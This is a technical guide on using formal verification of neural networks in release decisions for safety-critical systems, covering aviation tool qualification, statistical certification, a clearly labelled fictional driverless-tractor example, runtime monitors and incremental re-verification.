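The example requirements are not yet precise enough for a verifier to check. One is that the network "shall compute the angle" between the aircraft and the runway, with no limit on the error. A verifier needs a numerical limit, such as an estimate within one degree of the true angle. Another is that the training data must include all known variations that could affect the network's output. This could improve training, but it is a requirement on the data, so checking the finished network cannot show whether it was met. Paul and colleagues say that the quality of this second requirement was outside their scope.

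Innocuity was the hardest property to argue, because a network can misread an ordinary image that it has never seen, and the component cannot detect the error. The engineers therefore added two more cameras and networks, and required the flight management system to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This safeguard has weaknesses that a proof about one network would not reveal. If the aircraft is turned 1 degree from the centreline and the networks estimate 1, 4 and 4 degrees, two estimates agree, so the system would not announce a failure and may use the wrong value. Networks trained on the same data are likely to share such errors. The report also doesn't define a cycle. If each cycle took one second, the interval at which the training images were recorded, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would travel 300 metres before the system announced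 a failure.

If the filter rejects the images from all three cameras, for example in a sudden downpour, the autopilot loses its guidance, which the hazard assessment also classes as catastrophic. A stricter filter therefore reduces wrong steering but makes this loss of guidance more likely.

### Qualifying the verifier

If a manufacturer relies on a verifier instead of tests, the regulator will want to know why it should trust the verifier. Tool qualification means showing that a software tool can be trusted for the part its output plays in an approval. In aviation, the standard DO-330 defines five levels of qualification, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

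The level depends on what could happen if the tool fails. A code generator can introduce an error into the aircraft's software, so it needs TQL-1 for a Level A system. A verifier can only miss an existing error, so for the same system it needs TQL-4 if the manufacturer uses its proofs to justify dropping other checks, or TQL-5 if it only automates one check. A company that uses a verifier only to search for counterexamples, and keeps all its tests, may not need to qualify it.

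Even the lower levels take work that research groups have little reason to do. Someone has to write down what the tool must do in the project, test it against that description, control its versions and track known errors. TQL-4 also requires evidence about how the tool was developed. Academic teams often change their verifiers for the next contest, and the fastest verifiers depend on large machine-learning libraries and graphics drivers that other organisations update. The manufacturer also has to explain why the verifier is sound, which is difficult if the tool ignores rounding in its own calculations.

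A manufacturer can sometimes avoid qualifying a tool by checking its output. According to EASA, AI-based tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", and aviation has long applied the same principle to conventional tools. Counterexamples are easy to check. For proofs, the manufacturer could use a verifier that produces proof certificates and qualify only the certificate checker. For cars, ISO 26262 similarly bases the confidence a tool needs on whether it could introduce or miss an error, and on how likely someone is to notice that error.

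### What the work costs

Computing is the cheapest part of verifying a small network. A bank that ran 1,000 queries at 141 seconds each, the average time limit in the 2026 contest, would finish in 39 hours. At an assumed 2 dollars an hour for a cloud machine, this would cost about 80 dollars, less than a day of an engineer's time. Computing costs more for large image networks, as Boeing's experience shows, but most teams that choose a suitable target will spend far more on staff than on computing.

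Those people are hard to find. For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol questioned 130 specialists. Most blamed engineers' lack of training for industry's slow adoption of formal methods, and many also pointed to academic tools that nobody maintains professionally. The survey covered formal methods in general, and people who study them may overestimate how much training would help. Neural network projects are even harder to staff because they also need someone who understands machine learning and someone who knows the application. For the runway system, Paul and colleagues expect customers, safety engineers, system engineers, AI engineers and regulators to agree on the operating conditions before anyone can finish the requirements.

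Data can also be expensive. The same argument requires separate data for developing the network and for qualifying it, so that neither team can influence the other's results. The runway network used 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images, all from one simulated camera on the right wing in a flight simulator. A real project would need images from each of the three cameras, on many runways and in bad weather, and would have to collect the qualification set independently.

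Making a network easier to verify can lower its performance. The developers of the runway network kept it small so that they could analyse it with the verifier Marabou. They cropped each picture, reduced it to 128 by 256 grey pixels, divided it into 128 squares and kept one brightness value per square. This cut the number of inputs from 32,768 to 128 but discarded most of the detail. The network's error at night was four to six times as high as in other conditions. Darkness itself may explain much of that difference, but the report includes no comparison with a network given the full picture. A team that simplifies its inputs for a verifier should make that comparison before it counts the proof as a benefit.

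Published projects give only a rough idea of how long the work takes. MLEAP needed two years and three organisations, and its contractors still found that the tools for checking data required careful expert analysis. The runway system belongs to the third phase of a research programme whose earlier example was a Level D system, meaning its failure would have only minor consequences. Paul and colleagues write that much work remains before the approach is robust and practicable. These research projects had to develop methods as they went, so later teams should need less time.

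Some of these costs recur whenever developers retrain the network. Updating the verifier costs money too, because a qualification applies to only one version of it. A newer version might complete checks on which the old one timed out, but the manufacturer would have to qualify the new version or check its output another way.

Commercial tools can reduce part of the effort. MathWorks sells MATLAB functions that check the robustness of networks, and Numalis sells a tool called Saimple. Some free research tools rely on the commercial optimiser Gurobi, so companies should check the licence before they begin. Vendors can offer maintenance and user support, which academic groups seldom can, but buying a tool does not qualify it. The buyer should ask for qualification evidence that covers the exact version, the layers in the network and the kind of property being checked.

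### Certifying by sampling

Levy and Perl (2026) argue that regulators should accept a statistical bound instead of a proof. A public authority would decide how often a system may fail and which disturbances of its inputs it must tolerate. The developer would test the system on random samples and receive a certificate if an upper bound on the failure rate did not exceed the authority's limit. The tests can be run without access to the network's internals, so they would suit a bank whose supplier refuses to hand over the weights, a common problem that the Federal Reserve's guidance also mentions.

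The method has two layers. For a single image, a program called RoMA generates random disturbances and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to these values, after a mathematical transformation if necessary. From the curve, it calculates how often a wrong answer would win. A second program, gRoMA, repeats this for many images of one category, such as pedestrians, and averages the results. It then adds a margin for the possibility that the chosen images were unrepresentative by chance. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality,

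t = √(ln(1/α) / (2n)),

where n is the number of images and α the accepted probability that the bound is wrong.

For example, Levy and Perl describe an automatic braking system with a permitted failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the aviation limit for catastrophic failures. They present it as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate. They also write that the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give the result. With α = 0.01, a million images give a margin of about 0.0015, so the bound cannot fall below 0.15% even if the network makes no mistakes. Reducing the margin to 10⁻⁹ would require 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images per second.

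A different statistical test is far less demanding. If n independent samples contain no failures, the failure rate is below ln(1/α)/n with confidence 1 − α. Showing that the rate is below a limit of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion samples. A computer can generate that many disturbed copies of existing images, but nobody has 4.6 billion independent pictures of pedestrians. The limit is also per hour, whereas the test measures failures per image. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if every missed image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 10⁻¹⁴.

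RoMA uses a normal distribution to estimate rare events from common ones, which is meant to reduce the number of disturbances it needs for each image. Suppose the confidence in a wrong answer averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an error occurs above 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a normal distribution exceeds it about once in a billion tries. A thousand samples therefore seem to justify an estimated failure rate of about one in a billion. But if one disturbance in 100,000 sends the confidence to 0.90, a thousand samples will miss it 99% of the time, and the true failure rate will be 10,000 times the estimate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that narrow weaknesses can escape the samples and that some data do not follow a normal distribution even after the transformation. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality accounts only for the choice of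 images, so it does not cover this error.

In a comparison on the ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes. That is accurate enough to tell a network that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 10% of the time, but not to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion.

The score also depends on which images are tested. In the braking example, the developer tests only pedestrians that the network recognised before any disturbance. A network that misses every person in a wheelchair could therefore score very well, because those images are never tested. Readers of the certificate also need to know the network's miss rate on undisturbed images.

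Regulators would also have to control repeated attempts. With α = 0.01, an unsafe system has up to a 1% chance of passing a single test. If a developer could repeat the test on new samples 70 times without reporting the failures, the chance of passing at least once could grow to about 50%, so regulators would need a record of every attempt.

### When a proof adds something to a bound

A statistical bound describes how often failures occur, so it depends on the sample reflecting real use. Levy and Perl propose to divide the permitted risk among conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. If a car's network is allowed one failure in a million uses, and glare affects 5% of uses and causes a failure in one in 100,000 of those, glare accounts for half the limit. If the car later sells mainly in a sunnier country where glare affects 15% of uses, glare alone exceeds the limit by half, although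 the network hasn't changed. A proof that the network tolerates a stated range of glare would remain valid in both countries.

The difference is greatest when an attacker chooses the inputs. Levy and Perl limit their method to natural, random failures and exclude attacks. In fraud detection, a thief who finds the one payment in a million that the network misclassifies will repeat it, so its rarity in a random sample offers little protection. A proof covers that payment too, as long as the engineer included it in the query.

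Sampling may be the only practical choice for a large neural network that processes camera images, and it can cover disturbances that nobody knows how to write as inequalities.

A manufacturer can also combine the two methods. Suppose a verifier proves that a controller is safe in a region where the vehicle spends 99% of its time, and random tests in the rest show a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The overall failure rate is then at most 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. Showing this at 99% confidence by testing alone would take about 4.6 million samples with no failures, but with the proof it takes only about 46,000 failure-free samples from the unproved region. The share of time the vehicle spends in the proved region is an estimate from operating data, so the manufacturer has to keep measuring it after deployment.

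## A procedure for using verification in a deployment decision

No regulator prescribes how a company should use a verifier's results to decide whether to release a system. The procedure here has eight steps. Their order matters because a team that sees the results before deciding how they will affect release will be tempted to explain away the bad ones.

| Step | Who does it | What it produces | What stops the process |
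|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick the hazard and the network function behind it | Safety engineer, with the network's developers | A description of the hazard and a list of existing safeguards | An ordinary safeguard already prevents the failure |
| 2. Agree the property and its assumptions | Domain experts, with a verification engineer | Query files, a translation in plain words and a list of assumptions | The experts can't agree on a limit, or nobody can write the input condition |
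| 3. Fix what each result will mean for release | The person who will approve the release | Signed release rules | Nobody will say what happens after a counterexample or a timeout |
| 4. Search for counterexamples by testing | Test engineer | Counterexamples and a test log | Dangerous failures turn up throughout the operating domain |
| 5. Run the verifier | Verification engineer | An answer for every query | Most queries in a short trial time out |
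| 6. Check certificates and the deployed build | An engineer who did not run the verifier | Checked certificates and a comparison of outputs | A certificate fails, or the outputs differ by more than the tolerance |
| 7. Triage the counterexamples | Domain experts and developers | A cause and an action for each one | A dangerous counterexample has no remedy |
| 8. Record the result and its limits | Safety engineer; the approver signs | A release record | An assumption has no evidence behind it |

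In a small company one person may fill several of these roles, but the developer who trained the network shouldn't approve its release.

### A constructed example

This example and its numbers are fictional. A company wants to run driverless tractors in a container yard at up to 8 metres per second. The hazard is that a tractor hits a worker. A neural network controls the braking force. Its inputs are the tractor's speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle, the obstacle's speed, the slope and the brake pressure, each measured ten times a second over the past two seconds, for a total of 100 inputs.

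The tractor also has a conventional safeguard, a laser scanner that applies the brakes fully when anything comes within 5 metres. But the tractor can decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², so from its full speed of 8 m/s it needs 8² / (2 × 4) = 8 metres to stop. The scanner can't prevent a collision at that speed, so the network is worth verifying.

For step 2, the yard's drivers and brake engineers agree that the requested braking should change by at most 0.4 m/s² when the distance readings are wrong by up to 0.5 m and the speeds by up to 0.2 m/s, with similar tolerances for the slope and the brake pressure. This is local robustness with a separate radius for each kind of input. A network that never brakes would satisfy this requirement, so the team also tests whether the network brakes hard enough at each point they check.

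The network has 100 inputs, so the team does not expect a verifier to cover the whole operating domain. Instead, the team draws 1,000 moments at random from recorded trips and checks the region around each. It takes at most one moment from each trip, because two moments a second apart would be almost identical.

The approver then signs four release rules:

- If the network can brake too little in some conditions, the tractor may not rely on it in those conditions.
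- If the network can brake harder than necessary, the yard manager decides whether the delays are acceptable.
- A timeout counts as unproved, however many tests the region has passed.
- Only the experts who agreed the property may change it once the results are in.

The rules set no minimum for the share of proofs, because nobody can say how many more accidents would happen if the share were 87% instead of 90%. The share is more useful for comparing one version of the network with the next.

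Testing comes before verification because it finds failures quickly. Ducoffe and colleagues have published Airbus's sequence of attack, bound propagation and complete verification as a free tool called Airobas. In the yard, a similar attack finds violations around 37 of the 1,000 points. Of the remaining 963, the verifier finds violations around three, proves 870 locally robust and times out on 90.

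In step 6, an engineer from another team replays all 40 counterexamples on the tractor's computer and compares the computer's outputs with those of the verified network on several thousand recorded inputs. The outputs differ by less than 0.001 m/s². If the engineer can also prove a bound on the difference, the verifier can use a slightly stricter limit than 0.4 to allow for rounding. If the verifier produces certificates, a separate checker validates them.

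### What 870 proofs out of 1,000 mean

The sample gives an estimate for all the moments that the recorded trips represent. With a proved share p = 0.87 and n = 1,000 points, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.87 ± 0.021,

or about 85% to 89%. If the team could run the same verifier with the same time limit on every such moment, it would probably prove between 85% and 89% of them. The share that is actually robust may be higher, since some or all of the 90 unsettled points could be robust. In the sample it lies between 87% and 96%. The interval allows only for the luck of the draw. It does not allow for a change in the yard, such as a winter with ice when all the recorded trips took place in summer.

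None of these figures is a failure probability. A counterexample shows that at least one combination of sensor errors around a point causes a violation, but that combination may be extremely rare. Suppose it occurs once in a million times at each of the 40 points and never elsewhere. Violations would then occur in one of every 25 million moments (0.04 × 0.000001). Conversely, a network that never braked would be provably robust at all 1,000 points but would hit every obstacle in its path. To estimate how often the tractor fails, the company has to run it, or a realistic simulation, and count the failures.

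### Sorting the counterexamples

The experts convert each counterexample back into metres and metres per second, and look for its cause.

| Cause | Number | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The region includes distances below zero, which the sensor never reports | 4 | Add a lower bound and run the query again |
| The correct braking changes by more than the limit allows | 9 | Ask the experts whether the limit is too strict |
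| The network brakes harder than necessary | 7 | Ask the yard manager |
| The network brakes too little | 20 | Do not rely on the network in these conditions |

The second cause can look like a fault in the network. At 6 metres per second and 6 metres from a stationary obstacle, the tractor has to brake at 6² / (2 × 6) = 3.0 m/s². If the speed is really 6.2 and the distance 5.5, the correct figure is about 3.5. The difference is about 0.5, so even a perfect controller would break the 0.4 limit. The experts raise the limit to 0.6 at short distances. The 870 existing proofs remain valid because the new property is weaker.

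A verifier usually stops at the first violation it finds, so a region whose counterexample shows harmless extra braking could also contain an input for which the network brakes too little. For each of the 20 points that look harmless, the team therefore runs a second query that checks only whether the network can brake too little. In all 20 cases, the verifier proves that it cannot.

The experts also look for patterns in the counterexamples. Ducoffe and colleagues found that some of their network's 81 outputs were far easier to attack than others. They suggest attacking those outputs first in later versions, and reconsidering whether outputs that always fail are needed. In the yard, all 20 dangerous counterexamples come from the ramp to the upper level, where the slope exceeds 4%. The training data contained few examples of loaded tractors going downhill.

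### Retrain, restrict, add a fallback or refuse

The ramp supplied 100 of the 1,000 points. The results on and off it look like this:

| Location | Points | Proved | Counterexamples | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 100 | 46 | 30 | 24 |
| Rest of the yard | 900 | 824 | 10 | 66 |

Retraining would address the cause, and it would be the only sensible option if dangerous counterexamples were scattered across the yard. But the company needs several weeks to record more loaded descents, and a retrained network may fail somewhere new.

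Narrowing the operating domain works when a sensor can detect the bad conditions and the operator doesn't need to run the system in them. The company could keep the tractors off the ramp. The proved share for the rest of the yard is 824 out of 900, or 91.6%, but this may be too high because the team chose the boundary after seeing where the failures were. The team should draw a new sample from the rest of the yard before quoting a percentage.

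The company can't do without the ramp, so it considers a fallback. On the ramp, a conventional controller takes over and holds the tractor to 2 metres per second. A 6% descent reduces the available braking to about 3.4 m/s², but the tractor still stops in about 0.6 metres, so the scanner can protect a worker without the network. An aircraft might fall back on a lookup table, and an insulin pump on a cautious fixed rate. A fallback is useful only if it is safe at the handover, so the tractor has to slow down before it reaches the ramp.

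For the 66 timeouts in the rest of the yard, the team splits some of the regions and allows more time, but many stay unsettled and have nothing in common that a sensor could detect. So the approver refuses release at 8 metres per second. The tractors may start work at 5 metres per second, a speed from which they can stop in 3.5 metres even on a 4% slope, leaving 1.5 metres for the scanner's delay. At this speed the workers' protection comes from the scanner rather than the proofs, and the release record has to make this clear.

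The record also lists the version of every file, the source of the sample, all three counts, the changes to the property and the deadline for reviewing the speed limit.

### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A proof covers only inputs that satisfy its condition P. A runtime monitor can enforce P by checking that each reading is within the proved range and switching to the fallback if one isn't. For a proof over a whole region, such as property 3 for the ACAS Xu networks, this check is exact because the monitor receives the same numbers as the network.

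The tractor's proofs, by contrast, cover only 870 small regions in a space with 100 dimensions, so live readings will almost never fall inside one of them. A range check on the tractor only keeps it within the conditions the team sampled from.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a range check for a network that finds the runway in a camera image. Satellite positioning and motion sensors supply the aircraft's position and attitude, and the monitor accepts an image only if all six values are in range:

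| Quantity | Accepted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The same check is useful before training. Dario and colleagues applied it to the 12,212 training images and removed all but the 7,868 that were within the ranges. A monitor can enforce only assumptions about conditions that a sensor measures. The operating domain also required clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the monitor could not check this because the data set had no weather records.

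Range checks can also raise false alarms. Suppose part of the flat yard has a slope of 3.8%, the monitor hands over at 4%, and the slope sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. About 16% of the readings there will exceed the limit. At ten readings a second, the tractor would keep dropping to walking pace needlessly, and the operators would soon want to switch the monitor off.

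If the errors are independent, the average of 25 readings has a standard deviation of 0.04 points, so the limit is five standard deviations away and false alarms become very rare. But collecting 25 readings takes 2.5 seconds, during which a tractor moving at 5 metres per second travels 12.5 metres. The company could instead mark the ramp on a map, with a slow zone in front of it, and keep the slope check as a backup.

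Some assumptions concern frequencies rather than ranges, such as how often workers step into the road. A team that tests such an assumption every day at the 5% level will eventually get a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes monitors that keep the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level however long they run. In all 148 simulated cases in which the environment still fitted the model, the false-alarm rate over 300 runs stayed below that level.

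### Why unfamiliar images are harder to detect

A slope of 7% is outside a range that ends at 4%, but nobody has a list of ranges that separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Dario and colleagues therefore measured four simple properties of each image: brightness, saturation, number of edges, and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). Their monitor rejects an image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images, for example beyond a 1% threshold.

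If each of the four checks rejects 1% of normal images, together they reject between 1% and 4%. A camera that takes ten images a second supplies 600 during a one-minute approach, so even a rate of 1% means about six false alarms per landing. The system would need to wait for several alarms in a row before acting, which again adds delay.

Such a monitor may detect fog or a faulty camera, which change the whole image. It will probably miss the large white crosses that mark a closed runway, because they barely change the image's brightness or number of edges. Detecting a change in content requires a program that can interpret the scene, usually another neural network, which can itself fail. The monitored network can also give a wrong output for an ordinary image, which contains nothing unusual for the monitor to detect.

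Another kind of monitor checks values inside the network. Dario and colleagues recorded the last layer's values for runways that the network had located correctly, and grouped them into boxes. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the new values fall outside every box. This is also a range check, but the numbers have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't judge whether the limits are sensible.

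In service, the monitor has no access to the runway's true position. *Science of Safe AI*, a 2025 workshop report, names this lack of ground truth as the main limitation of runtime monitoring. Developers therefore have to measure a monitor's value beforehand, on images with known answers. Suppose the network is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects the outputs for 30 of those images and for 80 that the network got right. The safety gain is 30 images, the residual hazard is 20 and the availability cost is 80. Reporting only the safety gain would hide the remaining danger and the loss of service.

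These figures may not carry over to new conditions. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions. One monitor was set to a false-alarm rate of 5% on validation data, but its rate in the evaluation was 26.5%. When the robot carried on after an alarm, every monitor's alarm came too late for recovery in more than half of the episodes where both the alarm time and the last point for recovery were known. In many of those episodes the chance to recover ended early, so a late alarm does not always mean a poor monitor, but the robot still fails. A team should therefore test the whole process from the alarm to a safe stop.

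### What a team can reuse after retraining

After retraining, the hazard analysis, the requirement in physical units and the release rules usually still apply, but the team has to repeat the queries. Other changes need less work:

| Change | What remains valid | What the team has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Requirement and release rules | Tests, all queries, the build comparison, and any monitor that reads the network's internal values |
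| New scaling of the inputs | Requirement in physical units | The query files, then everything in the row above |
| New compiler or chip | Proofs about the idealised network | The build comparison and the margin for rounding |
| Narrower operating domain | Proofs for regions inside it | The sample behind the percentage, and the monitor's limits |
| Larger sensor error | Counterexamples | All queries that did not end in a counterexample |

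Old counterexamples make good first tests for a new version because replaying all 40 takes less than a second. But if the developers added those 40 cases to the training data, the original 1,000 points no longer represent the yard fairly. The team should keep the original points to compare the two versions, and draw 1,000 new points for the estimate.

The verifier doesn't have to start from scratch either. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presented IVAN, the first general tool to reuse a complete verifier's work after a network's weights change. IVAN saves the case splits that helped with the old network and starts with them on the new one. In a small example with four ReLUs, this reduced the number of times the verifier had to compute bounds from nine to three. IVAN computes new bounds for every remaining case, so unsuitable splits slow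 verification but can't produce a false proof.

In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a way to order the cases. Their tool, Olive, starts with those that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. They tested it on 1,445 queries about 15 altered networks, made by deleting 0.1% to 12% of the weights or rounding the weights to 8 bits. Olive can finish much sooner than IVAN when the property is false. If the property is true, both tools have to examine every case and take about the same time, so a team that expects most properties to hold will gain little from the new order.

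Zhang and colleagues chose perturbation radii that made the original proofs fairly long, most with 100 to 500 cases. Real projects contain many easier queries. In Airbus's study, bound propagation alone proved nearly all the verified properties for one network, so there were almost no splits to reuse. Both tools also require the new network to have the same layers and units as the old one. Pruning and rounding change a network less than training on new data does, and a network retrained from a different random start may differ too much from the old one for the saved splits to help.

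*MUC-G4* (2025) verifies compressed networks by reusing the contradictions that a logic solver found in the original network. The paper notes that some of the old cases may no longer apply after pruning.

If the weights change only slightly, an existing proof may carry over to the new network. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, a 2026 paper, derives a rule for transferring proofs from a pruned network to the original. If no output differs by more than τ between the two networks anywhere in the region, and the verifier has proved that the correct class leads by more than 2τ in one network, then the correct class also leads in the other. For example, with a proved lead of 0.5 and a τ of 0.2, a lead of at least 0.1 remains. The same rule works from an old network to a new one, but someone has to prove that their outputs differ by at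 most τ across the whole region, which may be as hard as verifying the new network.

### Savings when the network stays the same

Some methods speed up a series of related queries about an unchanged network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) does this in the verifier Marabou by storing combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that can't lead to a violation. They still can't lead to one if the input set shrinks, so the verifier can skip them in later queries. This suits a team that splits its unsettled regions into smaller pieces. Reusing the stored combinations after retraining would be unsound, because they may lead to a violation under the new weights.

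Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied templates, which are ranges of values at a middle layer from which the verifier has already proved the property. If a later query produces values inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In a network with L layers of equal cost and a template at layer k, the share of time saved is

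ρ × (L − k)/L − overhead,

where ρ is the share of queries that fit the template. With seven layers, a template at layer 2, a ρ of 60% and an overhead of 10%, the saving is 33%. If only 10% of the queries fit, the verifier becomes about 3% slower. Das and colleagues found that the share varies widely between networks. Their tool, FastCert, tries a few queries first and drops the templates if they are unlikely to pay off.

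| Method | What changes | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| IVAN (Ugare and colleagues) | Weights | 2.4 times as fast on average for image classifiers, 3.8 times for ACAS Xu |
| Olive (Zhang and colleagues) | Weights | 1.7 to 36 times as fast, depending on the network; median about 2.8 |
| IVAN, in the same tests | Weights | 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast; median about 1.9 |
| Learned conflicts (Elsaleh and colleagues) | Input set becomes smaller | Up to 1.9 times as fast |
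| FastCert (Das and colleagues) | Which pixels may change | 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method |

The methods were compared with different baselines, so the rows don't show which is best. Olive was compared with a standard branch-and-bound verifier on a cloud machine with 60 virtual processors. α,β-CROWN was hardly faster than that verifier in the tests, but it usually gets much of its speed from graphics processors, and the description of the machine doesn't mention any. Verifying from scratch with α,β-CROWN on suitable hardware may therefore be faster than reusing earlier work with a slower tool.

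Verifiers also keep improving. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a verifier to try out possible splits before choosing one. The paper reports that adding this to Marabou and α,β-CROWN solved up to 57% more queries. For a team with 90 timeouts, resolving some of them could be more useful than repeating the 870 proofs faster.

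### Verification in a release pipeline

Software companies already use pipelines that automatically test every new version of a program. A team can add verification to such a pipeline if it records which results depend on which files. When a file changes, the pipeline repeats only the work that depends on it.

*Learning to Formulate* (2026) measured the benefit of this approach in another field, the design of hardware and software for AI computing. Its system keeps a graph of definitions, assumptions and proofs, and rechecks everything that depends on a changed item. In a five-step design for matrix multiplication, this cut the number of solver queries from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.51 times as fast. The method is sound only if the graph is complete. If the tractor team forgot to list the file with the scaling constants, the pipeline would keep using old proofs after the constants had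 changed.

For a new version of the braking network, the pipeline could work as follows:

1. Compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, the query files, the scaling constants, the verifier and the compiler.
2. Replay the old counterexamples, and stop if a dangerous one still works.
3. Attack all the sampled points.
4. Run bound propagation on the points that survive, then a complete verifier on those still undecided, starting with the old splits where the tool allows it.
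5. Run the compiled program on the tractor's computer and compare its outputs with those of the verified network.
6. Apply the signed release rules, block the version if it breaks one, and otherwise send the record to the approver.

The pipeline may block a release automatically, but it shouldn't approve one, because the software can't determine whether the yard has changed or whether a new kind of counterexample is dangerous. With a limit of 100 seconds per query, 90 timeouts take two and a half hours on one machine, so the run can finish overnight.

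For a medical device with an authorised change plan, the proofs would be easier than the statistical evaluation. According to *Science of Safe AI*, medicine still lacks statistical tools for retraining models as new patient data arrive while keeping the evaluation rigorous.

### Which tools exist and which are missing

Free tools cover the middle of the procedure well and the two ends poorly.

| Task | Existing tools | Main gap |
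|---|---|---|
| Link a hazard to the network | Ordinary hazard analysis | No established method for networks that read images |
| Write the property | Vehicle, CAISAR, VNN-LIB | Conditions that describe realistic images |
| Search for counterexamples | Airobas, with the attack library CleverHans | A way to judge when further searching is pointless |
| Run the verifier | α,β-CROWN, Marabou, PyRAT, NNV | Stable versions with evidence for tool qualification |
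| Check the proof | Marabou's certificates and their checker | Certificates from the fastest verifiers |
| Check the deployed build | ONNX Runtime, for comparing outputs | Proofs that follow the compiled program's arithmetic |
| Triage counterexamples | Mostly scripts that each team writes | Grouping by physical cause |
| Monitor the system | Range checks; OpenOOD and pytorch-ood for images | Reliable detection of unfamiliar content |
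| Verify again after a change | IVAN, Olive | Networks with a new structure; support in the leading verifiers |
| Record the result | Version control and safety-case software | A common format for results and their limits |

Isac and colleagues count only a handful of attempts to make verifiers produce proofs that can be checked, a gap that matters most for high-risk uses. A team that needs both speed and proofs could use α,β-CROWN to find out which queries are provable, then run Marabou on those to produce the proofs, although Marabou may time out on some of them.

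The tools also don't fit together well. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two strengths, CAISAR's range of verifiers and Vehicle's link to proofs about the surrounding program. A team that wants both has to write the specification twice and show that the two versions mean the same thing. A first project can more realistically start with a small network, a short list of properties in VNN-LIB and a few of the team's own scripts than with a complete pipeline.
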